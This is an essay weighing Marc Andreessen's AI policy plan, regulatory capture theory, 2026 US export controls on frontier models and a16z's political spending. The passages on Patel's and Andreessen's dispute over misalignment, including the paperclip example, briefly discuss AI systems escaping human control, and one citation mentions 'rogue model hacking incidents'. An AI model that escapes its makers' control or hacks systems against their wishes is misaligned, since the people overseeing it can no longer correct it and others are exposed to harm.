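# Andreessen's "build fast, but no regulatory capture" plan and the objection that it is inconsistent

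## What Andreessen proposed and why

Marc Andreessen is an American software entrepreneur turned venture capitalist. At the University of Illinois he co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, which became the foundation of the early internet company Netscape. He later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backed 18 AI startups in 2022 alone, according to TIME. His nearly 7,000-word essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, ends with a plan for AI policy. The plan begins by saying that the largest AI companies should build as fast as they can but should not be allowed to use regulation to shut out competitors. Critics reply that these two demands are in tension, and that the plan suits the investments of Andreessen's own firm.

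In May 2023, before the essay appeared, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had asked Congress to license powerful AI, and Senator Michael Bennet had introduced a bill to create a federal AI agency. Andreessen said in a podcast interview, Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (quoted in Shin 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). He described an industry that outsiders had first dismissed as trivial and now condemned as evil, and he thought people in it owed the public an explanation of their work.

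Andreessen granted that new technologies have often led to bad outcomes, and he did not claim that a panic proves there is nothing to fear. He objected that panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern, and that "a variety of actors" were already using the panic over AI to demand new restrictions. His firm, a16z, recorded a conversation about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), and released it again on its podcast feed in 2026.

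### The five points

Andreessen's plan begins with the big AI companies. He wanted them to be free to develop the technology "as fast and aggressively as they can", but wrote that they should be "not allowed to achieve regulatory capture". He meant that they should not be allowed to establish a "government-protect[ed] cartel" that is "insulated from market competition due to incorrect claims of AI risk". Under those conditions, he thought the public would get the most out of these companies, which he called "jewels of modern capitalism".

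The last clause, about incorrect claims, can be read in two ways. He may have objected only to protection based on false alarms, in which case the plan leaves open what to do about a true one. Or he may have thought nearly all the alarms were false, so that "incorrect claims" describes the claims people were making. The rest of the essay supports the second reading. He rejected four of the five risks he discussed outright, and he thought existing law and better defences would be enough for the fifth, misuse.

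Startups, too, should build as fast as they can, and the government should neither protect their larger rivals nor help the startups themselves. Andreessen argued that even startups that fail do some good, because their presence keeps the big companies working hard. He was most absolute about open source AI, which is software whose code anyone may download, run and alter. He wrote that there should be "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He valued open source as competition and as a way for students without money to learn how to build AI.

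In his fourth point, Andreessen proposed that governments and companies work together to use AI for defence against criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. His examples earlier in the essay included cryptographic signatures that let people check whether a video is real, and the use of AI against hackers and biological threats. He also wanted the partnership to work on malnutrition, disease and climate. The last point concerns the possibility that China, and not the West, might win global dominance in AI, which Andreessen called the technology's single greatest risk. Borrowing Ronald Reagan's Cold War formula, "We win, they lose," he argued that private firms, scientists and governments should act "in concert" to make American and Western AI dominant everywhere, including in China.

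Andreessen opposed only one role for government in AI, which was deciding who may build the technology and how fast. He wanted government to play a large role in defence and in the contest with China.

### Two senses of regulatory capture

"Regulatory capture" has a narrow sense and a broad one, and much of the later argument depends on which one a speaker means.

Regulatory capture, in the narrow sense, is when established firms get the state to adopt rules, such as licences, that keep new competitors out. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may want cash from the state, control over who enters the market, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Cash is usually not the most attractive of these,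 because a subsidy draws in new firms and the old ones then have to share it. Stigler argued that this is why American oil refiners wanted import quotas instead of available Treasury money. A barrier to entry avoids the problem by keeping new firms out. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let a single new trunk line start since its creation in 1938, and he hypothesised that every industry with enough political power "will seek to control entry".

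In Stigler's paper, regulation does not always favor the largest firms. When the government handed out the oil quotas, the smallest refiners got 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. On this account, the firms that reliably lose from capture are those that do not exist yet. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article and that his "as a rule" generalization went well beyond his evidence. They also note that within about a decade the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which incumbents secure barriers to entry and keep them.

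In the broad sense, capture is industry influence that produces any policy against the public interest, including rules that are too weak or missing altogether. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This definition doesn't require the industry to want more rules. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms press to loosen or remove regulation, and judge it "probably now considerably more common" than pressure to expand regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a similarly broad definition for AI, in which industry co-opts regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare.

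Andreessen used the narrow sense of "regulatory capture" throughout. In his plan he treated capture and a protected cartel as the same thing, and he listed regulatory capture alongside "insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel" among the things self-interested firms get out of reform movements. He did not consider a company that lobbies to keep AI unregulated, which can be guilty of capture only in the broad sense.

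### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explained how capture would happen using a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle. While reviewing proposed federal regulations for a White House council in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised to find that many officials understood economics and that some businesses were afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for a day. Regulators are content too, Yandle wrote, because the rule is easy to administer.

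Yandle sharpened the theory sixteen years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that lasting social regulation needs both groups. Baptists supply a moral case that politicians can repeat in public, and bootleggers supply money and political influence. He also suggested looking for bootleggers in the fine print. They would never back a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because they want less competition, not less drinking. His best example is American clean air law. In 1977 Congress required every new coal-fired plant to install costly scrubbers, which clean the exhaust, even if the plant burned cleaner coal. This pleased environmental groups and also the producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because their western rivals lost the advantage of selling cleaner coal.

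Andreessen moved the story from Sunday closing laws to national Prohibition in the 1920s, then applied its two roles to the AI debate. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers, whom he did not name, are "CEOs who stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected", because the barriers would create a group of approved AI vendors protected from startups and open source.

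Andreessen also counted many apparent Baptists as bootleggers. He wrote that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic", whether from a university, a think tank, an activist group or a media outlet, is probably a bootlegger, and that professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". This stretches the theory a long way. Yandle's bootlegger profits from the restriction itself, because it removes his competitors. A safety researcher may well have a career interest in public alarm, but a licensing law does not give that researcher a market. Andreessen is accusing these people of ordinary bias, and the same charge would apply to anyone who makes money from the position they take on AI, including investors.

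Andreessen also differed from Yandle on the outcome. In Yandle's version, both sides get something. A Sunday closing law closes the bars, and a rule that enriches a bootlegger may still do part of what the Baptist hoped. Andreessen wrote, "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win", while the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. His evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but by his account the big banks took over the drafting and are now "much, much larger". Their growth after the law does not by itself show that the law caused it.

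Five weeks after the essay, Andreessen was blunter on an a16z podcast: "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate A.I.*). He described a paperwork barrier that would keep out any AI company without fleets of lawyers, former officials on the payroll and long compliance checklists. He thought the lobbying was aimed not only at startups but also at open source, which he considered worse. When asked which companies he meant, an a16z spokesperson declined to give examples.

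Like Andreessen, the think tank R Street has warned that industry may steer AI safety legislation to its own advantage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same fear among critics in July 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies were proposing certification schemes.

### The argument in premises

Much of the essay is invective, and Andreessen never set out his case step by step. At its strongest it runs roughly as follows.

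1. AI's benefits are very large. Human intelligence improves almost everything people do, and AI adds to the supply of it. Andreessen expected a patient tutor for every child, faster science, and rising productivity and wages, and he called the development of AI a moral obligation.
2. The main claims of risk are wrong. A machine is not alive, so it has no goals and will not decide to kill anyone. There is no fixed amount of work for machines to use up. Owners of AI get rich by selling it to everybody, so the gains will not pool at the top. Demands to suppress "harmful" output are a route to censorship. Misuse is real, but the crimes in question are already illegal, and code is too easy to copy for a ban to work.
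3. Competition spreads the gains. Sellers who want the largest possible market cut their prices until most of the world can buy. Andreessen cited Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and moved on to cheaper models, and the chatbots that Microsoft and Google were already giving away in 2023.
4. Only the state can end competition. Andreessen did not write this sentence, but his argument needs it. Every threat to competition in the essay comes from government, and he expected AI companies to "compete furiously" so long as they have to operate in a free market.

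The demand for speed follows from the first two premises. If the benefits are large and the dangers mostly imaginary, waiting gives up a great deal for almost no gain, and the rivalry with China makes waiting even worse. The ban on capture follows from the last two premises. The public receives its share only while companies compete, and only a barrier put up by the state can stop them competing. On this reading, both halves of the plan require legislators not to restrict who builds AI. To prevent capture, Congress only has to refuse the rules the companies ask for, without creating a new agency or taking action against them.

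The second premise is the most important because it supports both halves of the plan. If the risk claims are false, a licensing law reduces competition without making anyone safer. Andreessen's arguments for this premise vary in strength. He answers the fear of extinction by saying that machines are not alive and have no motives, which will not reassure anyone who worries that a program could pursue a badly chosen objective without any motive. "Even when the Baptists are right", he also wrote, bootleggers use them as cover, so his warning about capture could hold even if the risks were real. But a captured rule might still be worth having. Carpenter and Moss use the term weak capture for cases where the industry has bent a rule in its favour but the public is still better off than with no rule. They reserve abolition or wholesale replacement for strong capture, where the harm outweighs the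 good, and observe that writers who allege capture tend to go directly to deregulation.

Andreessen defends the fourth premise least. He did not discuss whether an AI market might close without help from the state, for example because of the cost of competing. Stigler offers him partial support. He wrote that firms have private ways of keeping rivals out, such as pricing tactics and buying up their supply chains, but that these are "vastly less efficacious" than an official certificate that a newcomer must obtain. That makes the state the best instrument for shutting out competitors, which is a weaker claim than the one Andreessen needs.

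## The charge that the two halves conflict

Read literally, the two halves of Andreessen's first point are consistent. Two instructions contradict each other only if nobody could follow both, and an AI company can build as fast as it likes without asking Congress for a licensing law. Making a better product is a different act from getting the state to shut out a rival. Governments let airlines undercut each other's prices, for example, but refuse to ground one airline's planes at another's request.

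Critics therefore need a weaker claim, either that following one half of the plan makes the other half harder to keep or that the plan gives nobody the means to keep both. The writer and humanities professor Alan Jacobs and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have each published a version of it. Two more versions, about concentrated power and enforcement, are reconstructions. No author seems to have put them to Andreessen in this form, although most of the evidence for them is public.

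### Whether racing concentrates power

The reconstructed argument about power is that letting big companies build at full speed would produce the companies best able to capture their regulators. Building the most capable models costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and those that succeed become very rich. Rich companies hire lobbyists, fund campaigns and supply the experts whom officials consult, and in time they use that influence to get the rules they want.

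Andreessen's essay answers the middle of this chain by arguing that startups and open source models undercut the leaders, so that customers "capture most of the generated value" and the leaders never get rich enough to be dangerous. It also implies an answer to the end of the chain, which is that a company, however rich, cannot obtain a protective licence from a state that doesn't issue any.

The makeup of the market fits the first link. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have a clear lead among American labs in the most capable models. The other American companies it mentions as building such models are Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, all far richer than any startup. One would expect this if entry is very expensive, although a short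 list of companies cannot show that cost is the reason.

The next step in the argument, from few firms to great wealth, is weaker. The R Street Institute cites research in which the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and says quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80 percent since 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI were startups not long ago, so newcomers have been able to break into the market, though their success does not show that the next startup could do the same.

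Open models partly support Andreessen's reply. In late 2026 the best of them trail the leading American models by some months, and the leading labs also have stronger unreleased models. A model a few months old can do much ordinary work, which limits what anyone can charge for that work, but a customer who needs the best system available will find it a poor substitute. Andreessen expected that "everyone gets the thing", but Anthropic and OpenAI at first offered their strongest cybersecurity models only to chosen partners, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

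The best source for the last link, from wealth to influence, is again the R Street Institute, which is on Andreessen's side of the policy debate. It points out that large incumbents have already paid the fixed costs of organising politically, while entrepreneurs who have yet to enter the market have no one to represent them. It also argues that companies under intense competition have the most to gain from a barrier to entry, so the pressure on AI developers to keep improving is itself a reason for them to turn to the state. If that is right, the critics hardly need the claim about concentration, because the competition Andreessen wants would give big companies a motive for capture even if it never made them rich.

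His remaining claim, that a state without power over entry has nothing worth capturing, is too strong. R Street's own list of favours includes subsidies, loan guarantees and legal definitions that push compliance costs onto other firms. A rich industry can also lobby a legislature that has no licensing law to pass one. The charge is therefore right that racing makes the ban on capture harder to maintain. It does not show that the ban must fail, because lawmakers can still refuse an industry that has the motive and money to lobby them.

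### Who enforces "not allowed"

Andreessen wrote that big companies should be "not allowed" to achieve regulatory capture, but he did not say who would stop them. He proposed no antitrust action, no limits on lobbying and no rule against hiring former officials. This omission is the other reconstructed charge, and American law makes it harder to answer. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not forbid companies to campaign together for legislation, even when they mean to hurt their competitors, so a company can lobby for a regulatory barrier without violating antitrust law.

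The natural defence is that the ban applies to legislators, who enforce it by not licensing anyone. This defence looked adequate for three years because Congress passed no licensing law.

The events of June 2026 are the best test of this charge. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, describes a review of up to 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, for models that the government selects through a classified benchmarking process. Companies could decline to take part, and the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

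Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which limit what foreigners may receive, to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

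On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had done it at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that by mid-July officials were also deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

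Adam Conner's Center for American Progress article recounts much of this history and argues that the steps together amount to licensing without a statute. His think tank has reason to criticise Trump, but a writer at the more technology-friendly Foundation for American Innovation independently reached the same view. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), that writer recalls predicting, when Trump signed the order, that it would become an involuntary approval system. The administration finished its framework for the reviews in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

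The problem for Andreessen's defenders is that the government controlled access to the market even though it had declined to require licenses. There was no licensing law, and the president had opposed licensing in writing, but the government used powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* treats the executive order as a continuation of the administration's usual method, which relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies.

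None of this was regulatory capture in the narrow sense. No evidence has emerged that a rival asked for the controls, and their target was one of the three leading labs. The industry as a whole did not welcome them either. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), technology companies that had bet on Trump's hands-off approach were "reeling", and some missed the regulation they had known under President Biden. But the government acquired a tool that a favoured company could later exploit. Conner gives the example of a president who holds back one developer's model while clearing that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested. Because the framework is secret, outsiders would struggle to tell such favouritism from a real security decision.

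The enforcement charge holds, for a reason Andreessen did not consider. Refusing to pass new laws leaves old powers in place, and someone has to write limits on those powers to keep incumbents from exploiting them. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override whenever the executive restricts a model. He would also give the president a clear but temporary power to impose such restrictions, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly objects less to the power than to its form, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system without any rhyme or reason". A plan that ruled out capture would need some such law, so Congress would have to do more than reject new regulation.

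### Acting "in concert" against China

Jacobs published a copy of Andreessen's essay with his own notes in the margins. Andreessen calls for using AI to strengthen cyberdefence and biological defence. Jacobs asks who would do this, since he sees these as jobs for nation-states and Andreessen as "a pretty extreme libertarian". He suspects that Andreessen welcomes government as long as it is "writing checks to M.A. and people like him", and objects only when it regulates. Beside the passage on beating China, he suggests thwarting China *without* enriching investors.

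Jacobs's suspicion about motive is separate from the question of consistency. As a charge of inconsistency, his note partly fails because Andreessen objected only to the state deciding who may build AI. A government can buy software from one company without forbidding another to sell it, just as an air force can order planes from one manufacturer while other manufacturers keep supplying airlines. Stigler's view that cash is a poor form of protection gives this reply some support.

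A contract differs from a general subsidy, though, because it goes to a named company. Andreessen said that startups should not "receive government assistance", but he set no such condition on the public-private partnership he wanted for defence and the contest with China. A large defence contract would help its winner pay for computing that a startup can't afford. He did not ask for open bidding or for a share of the work to go to new firms.

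Buying also gives the buyer leverage. Fenwick notes that the federal government is a significant customer for many of the companies it invites to take part in the supposedly voluntary reviews. In early 2026, Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms on which it would supply AI for classified systems, and the Defense Department set out to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that officials can use to keep a supplier out of government work. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. A purchasing decision had become a way to punish one firm in full view of a rival. The distinction between buying and barring is sound, but it needs rules to protect it when the government is the buyer.

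Open source raises a related tension. In a Stratechery interview, Ben Thompson asked Andreessen whether beating China was compatible with letting anyone download American models. Andreessen answered that Chinese espionage was so thorough that China probably got "nightly updates" from every lab anyway. If so, releasing models openly gives China nothing it doesn't already have. But China would also get whatever progress a faster American lab made, which weakens the case for racing unless the West can put the same technology to better use. By late 2026, the best open models were Chinese, so much of the outside competition that is supposed to discipline big American companies came from the country the plan wants them to defeat. Neither man raised this form of the problem.

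In the same interview, Andreessen was open to restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. If there was a way to keep China five years behind, he said, "fair enough", although he expected the Chinese to find a way around it eventually. That is a reasonable position, and by taking it he concedes that national security can justify letting the state decide who gets AI technology. Three years later, the Commerce Department used the same branch of law against an American developer. Andreessen did not endorse anything like that, but a government working "in concert" with AI companies against a foreign enemy will have security reasons for wanting a say in what the companies release, and his plan sets no limit on those reasons.

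### If some of the risks are real

The plan forbids protection that rests on "incorrect claims of AI risk", but some claims of AI risk could be correct. Suppose a law required every developer of a powerful model to spend $10 million testing whether it can escape human control. A company of Anthropic's size could easily afford this, while a startup that has raised $20 million would have to spend half its money. Anyone who opposes the law because it protects Anthropic from competitors also has to address the disaster it might prevent.

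Patel is a useful critic here because he agrees with much of the essay. He thinks that regulation often backfires, that clumsy attempts to regulate AI would probably do more harm than good, and that it would be bad for China to get ahead. He disagrees with Andreessen about misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and escapes their control. Andreessen had written that AI does not pose this risk because people build and own it. Patel replied that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. He also argued that much of the harm from China getting ahead would come from its likely neglect of misalignment, so it would be odd to beat China by neglecting the problem too.

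Patel was not the only critic who likes technology. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* agreed "100%" with Andreessen about the benefits but complained that he had psychoanalysed the worried scientists instead of answering them. Like Andreessen's firm, Point Nine is a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. It makes money when AI companies grow, so a professional interest in alarm cannot explain the objection.

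Andreessen gave Stratechery a fuller answer than he had given in the essay. He said the warnings are speculation because they contain no testable hypothesis. He also attacked the standard thought experiment, in which an AI system told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. He argued that such a machine would have to be clever enough to defeat every safeguard and yet so stupid that it cared only about paperclips. He added that chatbots were already good at moral reasoning. But being able to discuss morality is different from acting on it. Thompson pointed out that Andreessen's own view also separates intelligence from motives, since he expects machines with enormous intelligence and no drives at all. If the two can be separated, it is hard to see why a very capable system could not have a foolish goal.

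Thompson then asked Andreessen what would change his mind. He said he would worry if a system began to do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", such as building its own chip plants or hiring someone to kill him. Nothing that dramatic has happened, but Conner cites "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents" in his Center for American Progress article as a reason for Congress to act. Such incidents fall far short of human extinction, but they do count against the argument that software cannot act against its makers' wishes because it is not alive.

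The R Street Institute, defending Andreessen's position, argues that safety laws invite capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". It would rather leave safety to private bodies such as insurers and standard-setting groups, which would lose business if their assurances proved worthless. This would at least keep both halves of the plan, because an insurer cannot ban a startup. It should work tolerably well when the customer is the one harmed, but it is much less convincing for accidents that harm strangers, who never chose the product and cannot take their business elsewhere.

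This is the most serious of the charges, and it exposes a real conflict in the plan's wording. The ban on protecting big companies leaves room for a justified rule because it mentions only *incorrect* claims, but the promise of no barriers to open source "whatsoever" has no such exception. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. The government could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If such a model were truly dangerous, the government would have to stop it before publication, which the plan rules out.

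## The charge that the plan serves his own interests

Andreessen invests in AI companies for a living, and his essay accuses other people of holding their views for money. Jacobs pointed out in his last marginal note on the essay that Andreessen had condemned people "paid to attack AI" although "the more AI succeeds the more *he* gets paid". The technology critic Paris Marx wrote in the newsletter Disconnect in 2023 that Andreessen would profit because excitement about AI raises the value of AI companies in the short term, whether or not their products ever do what the enthusiasts promised. Marx also recalled that a16z had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency, and thought Andreessen needed a new story now that the crypto boom was over.

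Andreessen was open about his interest. Near the end of the essay, he wrote of the engineers who build AI that he and his firm were "thrilled to back as many of them as we can". The complaint is that he treated other people's income as a reason for suspicion, but not his own.

Marx and Jacobs explain why an investor would want AI companies to build fast. Another version of the charge, sometimes known as reverse regulatory capture, explains why he might also want to warn about capture. An industry that wants no rules predicts that its biggest firms will twist any rule to their advantage, which leads people who distrust big companies to help keep them unregulated. On this view, the two halves of Andreessen's plan are consistent because both protect his investments from regulation.

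### The bootlegger test

Andreessen's bootleggers profit from rules that shut out their competitors. On a strict reading, the label doesn't fit his firm, a16z, because it mostly campaigns against restrictions. In Yandle's story about Sunday closing laws, a16z is more like the owner of a legal bar, who loses a day's takings if the law passes. The owner isn't a neutral witness on whether alcohol is harmful, because he has money at stake, and a16z is in a similar position on AI.

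But Andreessen also extended the label "bootlegger" to people paid to spread alarm about AI. By that standard, a man whose income rises with confidence in AI is probably a bootlegger too. His own account of his business supports this. He told Stratechery that a16z is "a levered bet on the future", and that the way to ruin such a firm is to lose faith publicly, because founders notice when their investor declares a field finished. He also said that his responsibilities to companies mean he has to find things to say that are "palatable for the people who rely on me". An investor who follows that rule will praise AI even when it is doing badly.

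Andreessen's firm has a large financial stake in AI. It has invested in frontier labs, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and in many younger companies. By early 2026 it managed $90 billion in assets, according to the Bloomberg article *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026).

Some of those younger companies have reason to fear ordinary consumer protection rules. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, described 18 of the firm's investments for the Midas Project, a group critical of the AI industry. One of them, Doublespeed, received $1 million from a16z in October 2025. It runs thousands of fake social media accounts to make AI-generated advertising look like the work of real people. Others on the list sell AI companions, gambling, or help with cheating in job interviews. Johnston picked the most notorious cases,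 so the survey doesn't show what a typical a16z company is like, but it does show that the firm has money in businesses that stricter rules would hurt, even if no legislature ever regulated frontier models.

Andreessen also has a personal tie to one of the largest incumbents. He joined the board of Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2008, and VectorShift's director profiles list him as a current member. Meta nominated him for re-election at its annual meeting in May 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting*. As a director, he owes legal duties to the shareholders of a company that is spending heavily to compete at the frontier, while his firm campaigns for the startups below it. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Mike Masnick calls Meta "the most anti-little tech company around" and thinks Andreessen's role there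 makes the firm's talk of "little tech" seem insincere.

### Spending and access

Andreessen advised his readers to judge the people who build and fund AI by their actions, not their words. a16z's actions include a lot of political spending. In May 2026, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the firm and its founders had given $115 million for the 2026 midterm elections, more than Elon Musk or George Soros. Its breakdown came from The New York Times. The firm gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs it helped found to elect legislators friendly to AI. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates.) Another $47.5 million went to Fairshake, which backs candidates friendly to crypto. The firm and its founders also gave $12 million to President Trump's super PAC.

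Leading the Future copies Fairshake's method. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million to keep Katie Porter out of the Senate. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

The best-placed critic of this campaign is John O'Farrell, who joined a16z in 2010 as its first outside general partner and resigned in May 2025. In *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, published in The New York Times, O'Farrell (2026) wrote that Leading the Future had raised over $125 million and that he believed its purpose was "to intimidate politicians" who took too close an interest in governing AI. The group had spent $6 million on advertisements against Bores that hardly mentioned AI. One claimed that Bores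 had made his money building technology for the immigration police, which he denies.

O'Farrell still holds investments in a16z's funds, with large positions in AI. If lighter regulation makes those funds more valuable, he was arguing against his own financial interest, which makes his criticism more persuasive than most. He attributed his former partners' spending to a fear that bad regulation could cripple the technology, and did not accuse them of greed. He said he understood that fear, but called the campaign "a huge mistake". He also objected to the money that a rival group, backed by executives from Anthropic and others, had spent supporting Bores.

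His evidence for intimidation is suggestive, but campaigns generally advertise whatever moves voters, so the fact that the advertisements didn't mention AI doesn't prove much by itself. Other legislators could still see them as a warning, whatever they were about. The threat may not work, though. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, found that Bores gained support after the attacks began.

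Leading the Future's donors also fit poorly with Andreessen's theory. O'Farrell names Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, among them. Andreessen's essay called AI executives who want protective rules bootleggers, and OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for licensing. Yet Andreessen's firm was now pooling its money with Brockman's. The firm and Brockman may simply agree about the bills now under consideration. But it's hard to present the campaign as small companies fighting large ones when OpenAI's president is helping to pay for it.

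Beyond elections, the firm has a great deal of influence for a single investor. Birnbaum and Seddiq describe a16z as a key adviser on AI to White House officials and Republican congressional aides, and say it is working for a federal AI standard that could override state laws. Johnston says it successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws and notes that former partners took important government jobs. This influence amounts to capture in the broad sense only if the resulting policy is bad for the public, which the two sides dispute. It isn't capture in the narrow sense, since overriding state laws removes a cost for everyone and keeps no newcomer out.

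Masnick offers a different motive, concluding that Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz wanted access and power and that their real complaint "was never about *policy*." He cites a July 2024 podcast in which the two men explained their support for Trump. They complained that President Biden would not meet them and that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had turned down at least half a dozen requests. Trump gave them a three-hour dinner at his golf club, and they happily reported that they had discussed his AI platform with him.

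That goes too far. In the same conversation they discussed Biden's executive order on AI and Trump's promise to repeal it, and anybody who wants to change a policy will try to meet the people who make it. Masnick has a stronger case when he says they trusted too much in what Trump told them over dinner. By the time he wrote, the administration they had backed was using export controls against an American AI developer.

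### Whether his interest matches the public's

Andreessen wrote in the essay that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". Jacobs enjoyed the implication that doing so was still necessary. But the principle is sound, and it applies to Andreessen as much as to the people he attacked.

For example, Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, defended the firm's position on *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He criticised a Californian bill, SB 813, that would shield AI companies from some lawsuits if they chose to meet a set of safety standards. He argued that if meeting the standards cost too much, only the biggest companies could afford the shield. The host, Nathan Labenz, is more worried than Perault about dangerous AI, but he thought the criticism was worthwhile and planned to put it to the bill's supporters.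 Perault's salary gives him a reason to look for such flaws, but it doesn't affect whether the bill has this one.

A stronger reply is that the firm's interest matches the public's. An investor in new companies makes money when they can enter markets that older companies would like to close, and customers gain from the same competition. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) base their political position on this shared interest in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They call bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promise to support or oppose politicians on that issue alone, regardless of party. If they are right about where the firm's profits come from, it has a selfish reason to fight regulatory capture, and its wealth makes it a useful ally to the public.

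They write that dominant companies begin as startups and, once on top, try "to pull the rope ladder up behind them". Venture funds tend to earn most of their profits from the few investments that become dominant. While a fund still owns shares in such a company, it gains when the company keeps new competitors out. a16z's interest in open entry is therefore strongest in markets where its companies are still challengers, and weaker where it already owns part of the leader.

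The two interests also diverge over accidents, because a bet that makes sense for a fund can be one the public would be sensible to forbid. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into a startup that has a one in ten chance of returning $500 million and a one in ten chance of causing an accident that costs strangers $1 billion. On average the fund gets back $50 million for its $10 million, while the strangers lose $100 million. A court could order the startup to pay, but the startup couldn't do so if it were bankrupt, and the law rarely makes shareholders cover the rest.

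Perault has answered part of this charge by saying that people wrongly assume a16z would be happiest with no AI policy at all. Its funds last ten years, so it needs AI companies that stay healthy for a decade, and it would lose money if a boom ended in a crash because the products had hurt people. That should make the firm care about harms that frighten customers within the life of a fund, but much less about rare disasters or harm to people who aren't customers.

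The firm wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development. Perault insisted that this was a real programme and not a diversion. Prosecutors would need money, staff and technical training to prove, for example, that a company had used AI to discriminate, and legislatures might have to fill gaps in the law. Labenz objected that some harms are too large to deal with by punishment afterwards. Fining a laboratory, for example, would not make up for a leak that started a pandemic and killed ten million people. Perault replied that even after COVID, governments had not made research on dangerous viruses a crime, because the same research helps to prevent outbreaks. He also doubted that making companies publish safety plans would prevent many accidents.

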